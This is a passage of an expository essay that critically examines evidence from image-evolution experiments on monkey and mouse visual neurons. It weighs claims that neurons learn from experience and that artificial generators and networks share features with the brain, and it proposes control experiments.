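This control sometimes supports the claim that a feature was learned. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) describes a search for images that differ from one another but excite the same unit almost equally. Units in a trained network, VGG-19, tolerated much more variation than units in a copy with random weights, so the tolerance came from training. In *Look, Listen and Learn* (2017), the trained vision network had units with strong preferences for 10 of 34 kinds of action, and the trained audio network had such units for 11. Random versions of the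 two networks had them for only one kind each.

A control also needs a measure that training affects. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to break the activity of language models with trained and random weights into many candidate features. Another language model described each feature, and they scored the description by how well it identified text that activates the feature. In many settings, the scores were about as high for random models as for trained ones.

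A different measure did separate trained models from random ones. In the later layers of trained models, features responded to a wider variety of words and word fragments, while those in random models still responded to only one or a few. Similarly, the share of evolved images that people can name may be a poor measure of learning, even if training has changed the units a great deal.

### Neurons that seemed to recognise the staff

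Ponce and colleagues argue that experience shaped what monkey neurons respond to, based on sites such as Ge-7, whose evolved image resembles the masked staff. Part of this evidence does not depend on anyone judging a resemblance, because the photograph that excited Ge-7 most also showed a familiar person in a mask and gown.

But the preference might have existed before the monkey met anyone in a mask. A pale mask puts a light area below two dark eyes. Ponce and colleagues describe a similar layout in the image evolved by Ge-17, another site in the same monkey, which had a tan area with two large black dots side by side and a light area below. They classify Ge-17 as selective for monkey faces. A neuron that responds to dark spots above something pale might favour both masked people and monkeys, whatever the animal had seen.

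An evolved picture could also resemble something familiar by chance, because there were 46 experiments and the monkey knew many things, including carers, cage mates, food and toys. If each run had even a 2% chance of producing a picture that reminded someone of the monkey's surroundings, at least one of 46 independent runs would do so about 61% of the time. The 2% is invented, and repeated runs at one site are not independent. Chance cannot explain why Ge-7 also preferred the matching photograph, but a general preference for that layout could.

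Familiarity can also make neurons fire less. In *Cascades of neuronal plasticity in the macaque visual cortex*, Koyano, Esch and colleagues (2022) tracked neurons in a face-selective area over several weeks as monkeys repeatedly saw initially unfamiliar faces. The later part of the response gradually weakened over two to twenty days, depending on the neuron. So the people monkeys see every day would not necessarily evoke the most spikes, even from neurons that had learned to respond to them.

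A better test would be to show the same photographs to monkeys that had never seen this clothing, along with photographs of strangers wearing it and of familiar staff without it. If face-preferring sites in those monkeys responded just as strongly to the masks and gowns, there would be no reason to attribute the response to experience. The case for learning would be much stronger if only sites in the monkeys that knew this clothing preferred it to other clothes with a similar layout of light and dark.

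### Monkeys raised without faces

Ponce and colleagues cite a deprivation experiment to support their reading. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) wore welders' masks while raising three macaques by hand. The monkeys had toys and played often, and they could hear and smell other monkeys but not see them. The team then used brain scans to look for face patches, regions that respond more to faces than to objects.

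All four normally raised monkeys had clear face patches by 200 days old. The three deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent or no face-selective responses. They developed regions for hands, bodies and scenes, which they had seen often, and the map of the visual field across their cortex was normal. Poor health or a general lack of stimulation would probably have affected those regions too. In the deprived monkeys, the regions that normally contain face patches still responded to faces, but less than to hands or objects.

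If four of the seven monkeys were going to develop face patches regardless of how they were raised, the chance that these would be exactly the four normally raised ones is 1 in 35. But three animals are too few to estimate precisely how often face patches develop without experience. Although none of the three developed them, the true rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

The experiment bears directly on the second term of the equation for L. The earlier likelihood calculation used an assumed 50% chance that a neuron would respond to faces without having learned to. The experiment is a reason to lower that chance, which would raise the ratio for the learning claim above 2. But the inference from patches to neurons is uncertain. Each point in a scan pools the activity of many neurons, so scattered face neurons could exist where a scan shows no patch.

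Arcaro and colleagues conclude that experience is needed for the "formation, or maintenance" of face patches. If it is needed for maintenance, monkeys are born with the beginnings of face patches and lose them if they see no faces. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, later exposure to faces never made the deprived monkeys' face regions as strong as normal. That fits a critical period early in life, but it doesn't show whether the monkeys were born with the beginnings of face patches.

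Evidence from newborns might settle this, but researchers disagree about how to interpret it. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* reports scans of normally raised infant monkeys, two of them from the age of ten days. Baek and colleagues cite these scans as evidence of an early template for faces. Arcaro and colleagues point out that the early regions responded more to faces than to scenes, but no more to faces than to objects. They suggest that the regions begin with a map of the visual field and a bias towards curved shapes, and become selective for faces because infants learn to look at them. On this account, wiring present at birth determines where the patches form, but their selectivity for faces is learned.

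Other findings, however, suggest that responses to faces can develop without seeing them. *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* reports face-selective responses in the fusiform gyrus of people blind from birth as they touched 3D-printed faces. Their selectivity cannot have come from seeing faces, though it might have come from touching them. *Face processing in animal models* cites evidence that Japanese macaques raised without seeing faces still preferred to look at them. Arcaro and colleagues reply that those animals' preference for faces over objects was not statistically significant. That weakens the evidence for an innate preference, but a non-significant result in a small group does not show that the animals had no preference.

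Evolving images in deprived monkeys would connect these findings to the masked staff. The deprived monkeys are raised by people in welders' masks, while other monkeys see carers in surgical masks. If this difference in experience shapes the evolved images, people should be able to sort the images into the two groups without knowing which monkey produced each one.

### Evolving images before and after training

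Training adult monkeys on new objects gives experimenters more control and doesn't require depriving infants. Earlier training studies suggest that neurons in IT could change enough for this to work. In *Experience-Dependent Sharpening of Visual Shape Selectivity in Inferior Temporal Cortex* (2005), monkeys learned to categorise shapes always shown at one orientation. The researchers then compared neurons' responses to those shapes with their responses to rotated copies, a control within the same animal. In another experiment, seven juvenile monkeys learned three sets of shapes and developed regions that responded selectively to each set.

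An experiment with evolved images could run as follows.

1. The experimenters design ten families of unfamiliar objects, similar in colour, size and complexity. For each monkey, they choose five families at random for training.
2. They train a generator on images that include none of these objects, then check that it can draw all ten families about equally well.
3. Before training, they evolve several images at each recording site and measure the site's responses to photographs of every family.
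4. The monkeys learn to tell the objects in their five families apart over several weeks. Control monkeys see the same objects equally often while doing an unrelated task, and a second control group doesn't see them at all.
5. The experimenters evolve images at the same sites again, with the same generator, settings and starting codes.
6. Judges who know nothing about the monkeys or the timing match each picture to the family it most resembles.

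Let T be the share of judgements that pick one of a monkey's five assigned families. In the control monkeys, these are five families chosen the same way but not used for training. The effect of training is

(T after − T before) in trained monkeys − (T after − T before) in control monkeys.

Subtracting the earlier score removes any initial resemblance, and subtracting the controls' change removes the effects of time and repeated testing. Comparing with the monkeys that only saw the objects isolates the effect of the task, and comparing the two control groups with each other isolates the effect of exposure.

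Choosing the training families at random also allows a stronger statistical test with few animals. With two trained monkeys and two controls, there are only six ways to assign the monkeys to groups, so a comparison based on that assignment cannot give a p-value below 1/6. But there are 252 ways to choose five families from ten, so even a single monkey can give a p-value of 1/252, or about 0.4%, if the trained families show a larger increase than any other choice of five would.

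The generator requirement looks achievable. Ponce and colleagues tested their generator on images outside its training categories and styles, including a Monet painting and a ceramic jar, and found codes that approximately reproduced them. Unfamiliar objects might be harder to reproduce, so each family of objects would need its own check.

Keeping track of the same neurons is more difficult. Ponce and colleagues report that their sites kept similar category preferences across days, with correlations above 0.89, but training takes longer. Koyano and colleagues used electrodes that can follow individual neurons for weeks. If an electrode picked up different neurons after training, experimenters could still compare the average change across an array but could not say that a particular neuron had learned.

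If the evolved pictures came to resemble the trained objects only in the trained monkeys, this would be strong evidence that training had changed what excites the neurons most. If no such resemblance appeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because repeated exposure can weaken responses. A neuron might become better at distinguishing the trained objects while firing less to all of them, and a search for the highest firing rate would then move away from what the neuron had learned. Showing the photographs from the third step again after training would reveal this. The experimenters could also score the evolution using only the early part of the response, which should be less affected by adaptation.

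## Whether a neuron's choice validates the generator or an artificial network

The learning claim uses an evolved image as evidence about a neuron's past. The correspondence claim uses the same experiment as evidence about the software. If a neuron can guide a generator to an exciting image, the reasoning goes, then the generator must organise the visual world somewhat as the brain does. As an argument:

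1. The neuron's responses steered the generator to images that excite the neuron.
2. Steering is easy only if the generator's code matches the neuron's tuning.

Therefore the generator represents what the neuron represents.

The rise in firing rate is good evidence that the neuron steered the search. The argument's weak point is its premise that easy steering requires a match. Researchers can test that premise without a brain by building units with known tuning.

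### What steering requires

Let δ be a small change to the latent code. The image then changes by about Jδ, where J lists how much each pixel shifts with each number in the code. The response changes by about

Δf ≈ ∇f · (Jδ),

where ∇f lists how much the response rises when each pixel gets brighter. The search has something to climb as long as some direction in the code alters the image in a way that affects the neuron. DeePSim's code has about 500 directions that visibly alter the image, and a neuron would have to be insensitive to all of them to leave the search with no slope at all. Noise raises the bar in practice, but what steering needs is some overlap between code and tuning, which is much less than a match.

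Ponce and colleagues used an artificial unit that only measured how close an image was to a photograph of Neptune. It steered DeePSim successfully, but that is no reason to conclude that the unit and the generator represent the world in the same way.

Steering also reveals nothing about individual latent variables. Suppose someone rotated DeePSim's code at random, so that each new number was a mixture of all 4,096 old ones. If a latent variable had matched a feature in the brain before, it would no longer do so. But CMA-ES starts by sampling equally in all directions, and none of its rules favour the original axes. With the starting codes rotated too, the search would do just as well. (The original genetic algorithm copies single numbers from parent to child, so for that algorithm the axes do matter.)

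Difficult steering also does not show that the features differ. In a 2026 study, Wang and Ponce simulated a unit whose response peaked at 1 at one preferred point and fell off evenly around it. They placed invertible networks of increasing depth between the code and the unit, so a code for the preferred point always existed. But the best response the search found fell as the networks got deeper, whether the search used gradients or CMA-ES.

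They count this as a loss of alignment because they define alignment as a relation between the generator's mapping and the neuron's tuning. That definition is reasonable, but alignment in this sense isn't the same as sharing features. The simulated unit's preference stayed the same, and only the route to it became more tangled.

### How much success depends on the recording

A search can also succeed or fail because of the recording site. In PIT, each generator succeeded in roughly six sessions out of ten. Both succeeded in 52 of the 106 sessions and neither in 26, compared with about 41 and 15 if success with one had been unrelated to success with the other. Wang and Ponce suggest that factors such as responsiveness or signal quality partly determined success with both.

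The generators therefore gave different results in only 28 sessions, with DeePSim alone succeeding in 15 and BigGAN alone in 13. In the other 78, both succeeded or both failed. A successful run in PIT is good evidence that the site is responsive and has a usable signal, but much weaker evidence about the particular generator.

### The shift along the visual pathway

Wang and Ponce have a better argument than the fact that the search succeeded. DeePSim's advantage over BigGAN shrank along the visual pathway. In sessions where both searches worked, its clear lead in V4 had almost vanished in PIT (0.821 of the session's maximum against BigGAN's 0.820). They reason that if BigGAN were simply harder to steer because it is more complex, DeePSim should have produced stronger responses in every area.

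This comparison is convincing, within limits. Both generators ran on the same site in the same session, so a weak signal cannot explain the change. The search settings cannot explain it either. Wang and Ponce call these settings identical, although they used a step size of 3.0 for DeePSim and between 0.06 and 0.4 for BigGAN. But they chose the step sizes beforehand on artificial units and did not adjust them to favour one brain area over another.

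The argument rules out a generator that is harder to steer by the same amount for every neuron, but not one whose difficulty depends on the size of the feature. If it is hard to alter a small patch in a BigGAN image without altering the whole object, BigGAN's disadvantage should shrink in PIT, where neurons respond to larger areas, even if its code has nothing else in common with their tuning.

The success rates also suggest that the two generators performed similarly in PIT mainly because DeePSim did worse there. From V4 to PIT, the rate fell by 34 percentage points for DeePSim and rose by only 9 for BigGAN, which could be due to chance. Noisier recordings in PIT might have hidden a larger improvement with BigGAN.

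Speed is the other evidence for a closer match. When both searches succeeded in PIT, BigGAN's took 17.7 generations on average to get most of the way to its peak response, and DeePSim's took 22.3. However, the paper defines this measure in two ways. In the main text, it is the number of generations until the response has made 80% of its total increase, and in the methods section, it is the number until the response reaches 80% of its maximum. By the second definition, BigGAN would finish sooner just because its first images already excite PIT neurons more. Wang and Ponce report that alternative measures gave similar results, but BigGAN's smaller code could also make the search faster.

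The shift is still informative about neurons, since it shows that tuning in PIT relates to these two generators differently than tuning in V4 does. Wang and Ponce go further and take it to support the hypothesis that higher visual areas can increasingly recover object-related variables from an image. But their other findings make it hard to interpret the shift as a match between PIT tuning and BigGAN's own variables. Half of BigGAN's code sets an object category, whereas they conclude that PIT sites respond to local motifs that recur across different objects. In their example, a single neuron might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge, which no single BigGAN category covers.

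Even if the shift reflected a real match, nobody could yet say what matched, because the generators differ in architecture, training objective and features, as Wang and Ponce acknowledge.

### Artificial units as stand-ins for neurons

Wang and Ponce ran the same comparison on four convolutional networks, two versions each of ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B6. They took 50 units from each major layer and ran ten searches per unit with each generator. DeePSim produced higher activations in every layer, including the last, where each unit stands for an object category.

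That last layer is a useful check on the argument because its units are known to have learned to respond to ImageNet's categories, and BigGAN has a code for each of them. If the generator that activates a unit most strongly were the one that shares its features, BigGAN should have won easily, but DeePSim won. Wang and Ponce attribute this to a bias towards texture that other researchers have found in such networks. DeePSim's greater flexibility may also let it produce images that activate a unit more strongly than any picture of its category. On either explanation, the higher activation does not show which generator's variables correspond to what the unit learned to recognise.

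Wang and Ponce measured alignment more directly and got a different result. They tested how well a linear function of the generator's code predicts the activation of each of 21,096 units in CaffeNet. With BigGAN, the prediction improved in deeper layers, mostly because of the half of the code that sets the category. With DeePSim, it was weaker and showed no clear trend, even though DeePSim's code comes from a near-copy of CaffeNet. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the tests used different networks, but together they show that either generator can seem better aligned depending on how researchers measure alignment.

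The comparison with neurons counts against using these networks as stand-ins for the brain. Wang and Ponce ran the networks first, then tested whether the preference for DeePSim would hold in the visual pathway. It held in V1 and V4 but not in PIT. Anyone who had evolved images only for a network's last layers and used the results to predict PIT would have chosen the wrong generator.

The networks did reproduce the direction of the brain's trend, because DeePSim's lead also narrowed in their deeper layers. This makes the trend less distinctive, since it might arise in any layered system whose later units combine information from larger areas.

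Part of the mismatch may come from timing. BigGAN's images evoked more firing than DeePSim's only in the later part of the response in PIT, whereas most vision networks compute a single response to each image. A fairer test would give the artificial units noise and a maximum firing rate, as real neurons have. If the last layer then showed no preference between the generators, the gap between network and brain would be smaller than it now appears.

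Another mismatch comes from an experiment that used no generator. Zhang, Hartmann and colleagues (*Brain feature maps reveal progressive animal-feature representations in the ventral stream*, 2025) recorded from neurons in V1 and V2, V4, and PIT while monkeys viewed natural scenes. They shifted each scene so that different parts fell on the small region the neurons respond to, then assembled the responses into a heatmap of the scene. The neurons responded to the whole scene but favoured parts of animals, such as faces and hands, over objects in general. This preference grew stronger along the ventral stream.

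*When Neurons Discover on Their Own*, Zhang and Ponce's summary of that study, reports that very few artificial networks had the same focus on animals, even among those trained on massive datasets. This finding addresses the correspondence claim more directly than steering does, because it compares how neurons and networks respond to the same ordinary photographs.

Zhang and Ponce describe the heatmaps as free of labels and biases from the investigator. That is a little strong, because people took the photographs and selected the scenes, and photographers tend to put animals in sharp focus. Since the preference for animals appears even in V1, some of it could reflect contrast or fine detail. The networks would still have failed to reproduce it, since they presumably received the same contrast and detail, but they would have failed to reproduce a response to those features as well as to animals.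 The few networks that did show the preference should also be tested on new scenes, because a large enough set of networks will include some that match by chance.

### Finding a network's feature in a brain

The case for correspondence between artificial networks and brains would be stronger if researchers took a feature known only from an artificial network and then found it in neurons without using a generator. A generator's biases could not explain that agreement.

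Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed this test in *Zoom In* while discussing universality, one of their three "speculative claims" about neural networks. Universality is the idea that similar features, and similar connections between them, form in different networks trained on different tasks. They had seen a few simple features recur in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, but called this evidence anecdotal. They also asked whether brains might learn the same features. If biologists found a previously unknown feature that an artificial network had predicted, they wrote, it would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors to them as a candidate.

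Naming the candidate beforehand matters because anyone who compares enough network features with the neuroscience literature will find some resemblance by chance. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in several networks, but these are weaker evidence because neuroscientists already believed that brains had them and the researchers knew what to look for.

Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, describe the candidate in detail. Spatial frequency is how finely a pattern repeats, so fur has a high frequency and a blurred lawn a low one. In one early layer of InceptionV1, they found fifteen units that respond to high frequency on one side and low frequency on the other. Several kinds of evidence agree:

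- Images optimised from random noise, without a trained generator, show the contrast between the two sides.
- So do the photographs that activate the units most, often a sharp object against a blurred background.
- Artificial patterns with a different frequency on each side activate each unit only within a limited range of orientations.
- The weights show how the units work. Each one combines signals from two groups of earlier units, one for high frequencies and one for low, with opposite effects on the two sides.

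The next layer uses these units largely to detect boundaries between objects. Schubert and colleagues found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, each about a third of the way through the network, and possible examples in an AlexNet trained on scenes. Much more is known about these units than about the "face" in an evolved image, because the weights confirm what the pictures suggest.

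### Two-part receptive fields in mice

Five years later, in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues reported mouse V1 neurons with a similar property. They built digital twins of the neurons and searched for the image that excited each one most. They then looked for 20 more images that differed from each other as much as possible while keeping the predicted response at 85% of the maximum or higher.

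For many neurons, these images had one part that hardly changed from image to image and another that could show almost any piece of a particular texture. In about 77% of neurons, the texture part had the higher spatial frequency.

The researchers showed the images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons, the varied images evoked 75% of the response to the best image, fairly close to the predicted 85%. The team also built simplified images from one fixed part and one textured part. These evoked 86% as much firing as the varied images, while images made entirely of texture evoked only 31%. Covering the fixed part of the best image lowered the response to 74%, and covering the texture lowered it to 33%. The two-part structure is therefore a property of the neurons and not just of the model.

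In their discussion, Ding and colleagues say that the two-part neurons closely parallel high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks, citing Schubert and colleagues, and suggest that brains and these networks may share this feature for detecting boundaries. They present the parallel as something they noticed in the results, not as the outcome of a planned test. This is an advantage because the search was not designed to find a frequency difference and could have turned up something else. But it also means that nobody had decided in advance what would count as a match.

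The match is only partial. The main finding in the mice is that one side of a neuron's receptive field needs a fixed pattern while the other accepts any piece of a texture, and nobody has shown this for high-low frequency detectors. The numbers differ too. Fifteen units in one layer of InceptionV1 are high-low frequency detectors, while most of the mouse neurons showed a frequency difference. Olah and colleagues also thanked Sophia Sanborn, a co-author of the mouse study, for discussing connections between their work and neuroscience. This could not have affected how the neurons responded, but it makes the later comparison less surprising.

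The claim about boundaries relies most on the digital twins. Ding and colleagues took photographs of birds and replaced the bird and the background with striped patterns. The twins predicted that 99.1% of the neurons would respond most to an image containing a boundary. For 39.2% the two sides of that boundary differed only in frequency, for 21.6% only in orientation, and for the rest in both. The mice never saw these images. In *How mice see* (2026), a press release from the Bernstein Network, an association of computational neuroscientists, co-author Alexander Ecker says that experiments in real mouse brains confirmed the properties the model predicted. That holds for the two-part structure, but the preference for boundaries between striped patterns remains a prediction.

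The twin is a convolutional network fitted to responses to ImageNet photographs. If such networks tend to form high-low frequency detectors, the preference might come from the twin rather than the neurons. Two results make this less likely. Simulated versions of the classic V1 cells, put through the same procedure, mostly preferred a single striped pattern without a boundary, so the procedure does not produce the preference for every cell. The images with two different frequencies also excited the real neurons. The team could settle the matter by showing the mice the striped birds and versions in which both sides have the same frequency.

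The mouse result is better evidence for correspondence than any successful steering, because the description came first and the neurons' responses could have contradicted it. It supports the narrow conclusion that some networks and mouse V1 share a way of responding to changes in spatial frequency. It provides no support for DeePSim or BigGAN, and very little for a match between a network's later layers and monkey IT.

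### Controls for the correspondence claim

Steering experiments could become more informative if experimenters varied the generator's code without varying the images it can draw. They would put an invertible network T in front of DeePSim, so that the generator becomes G(T(u)) and the search adjusts u. Because T is invertible, the generator could still draw exactly the same images, but the code would be organised differently.

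Wang and Ponce's simulation suggests that scrambling the code would slow the search for any unit, so the experimenters would need a comparison unit, such as the one that measures how close an image is to a photograph of Neptune. If scrambling slowed the neuron's search much more than the comparison unit's, the neuron's tuning would probably follow the code's original organisation.

An untrained DeePSim with random weights would show how much steering depends on what the generator learned. One trained on satellite photographs or medical scans would show whether the generator had to learn from everyday scenes. Neither would have the same range as the original, so each would first need its own range check on the neuron. If a neuron steered the satellite-trained generator just as easily as the original, then easy steering would be no evidence that the generator and the brain had learned the same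 features.

The claim can also be tested without steering. The experimenters would choose several hundred images that both generators can reproduce closely, show them to a neuron, and fit its response r as

r ≈ w · z + b,

where z is an image's code and w and b are fitted to half of the images. The other half would show how well each generator's code predicts the neuron. The comparison should include a description of the same images from an untrained network, cut down to the same number of variables. Since every code describes the same images, neither range nor the search algorithm could affect the result.

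The most useful images for testing artificial networks are those on which rival models disagree. *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain* applies this idea to the layers of a single network. The researchers made images for which each layer gives a different pattern of similarities, then looked for those patterns in brain scans. They fitted the relation on all participants but one and tested it on the person left out. Nine of the twelve layers had a significant match somewhere in the brain. The other three did not, which shows that the test does not find a match for everything. But a match in the pattern of similarities does not show that any neuron shares a feature with any unit, and other networks might match as well.

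Wang and Ponce have suggested that areas further forward in IT might align even more closely with BigGAN. A team could test this prediction by committing, before recording, to a minimum lead for BigGAN and a definition of success. The team should also compare sites in different areas that respond to equally large parts of the image, since BigGAN's handicap may depend on feature size. If BigGAN's lead still grew from area to area among those sites, feature size could not explain the trend.

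Testing universality requires a similar commitment and a way to estimate how often matches occur by chance. Researchers could list ten features that recur across networks and ten decoys, which are equally complex features that those networks lack. They would write down what would count as finding each one in a neuron. Physiologists who did not know which features were decoys would then search for all twenty. If they found seven of the network features and two of the decoys, they would have found network features in the brain 3.5 times as often as decoys.
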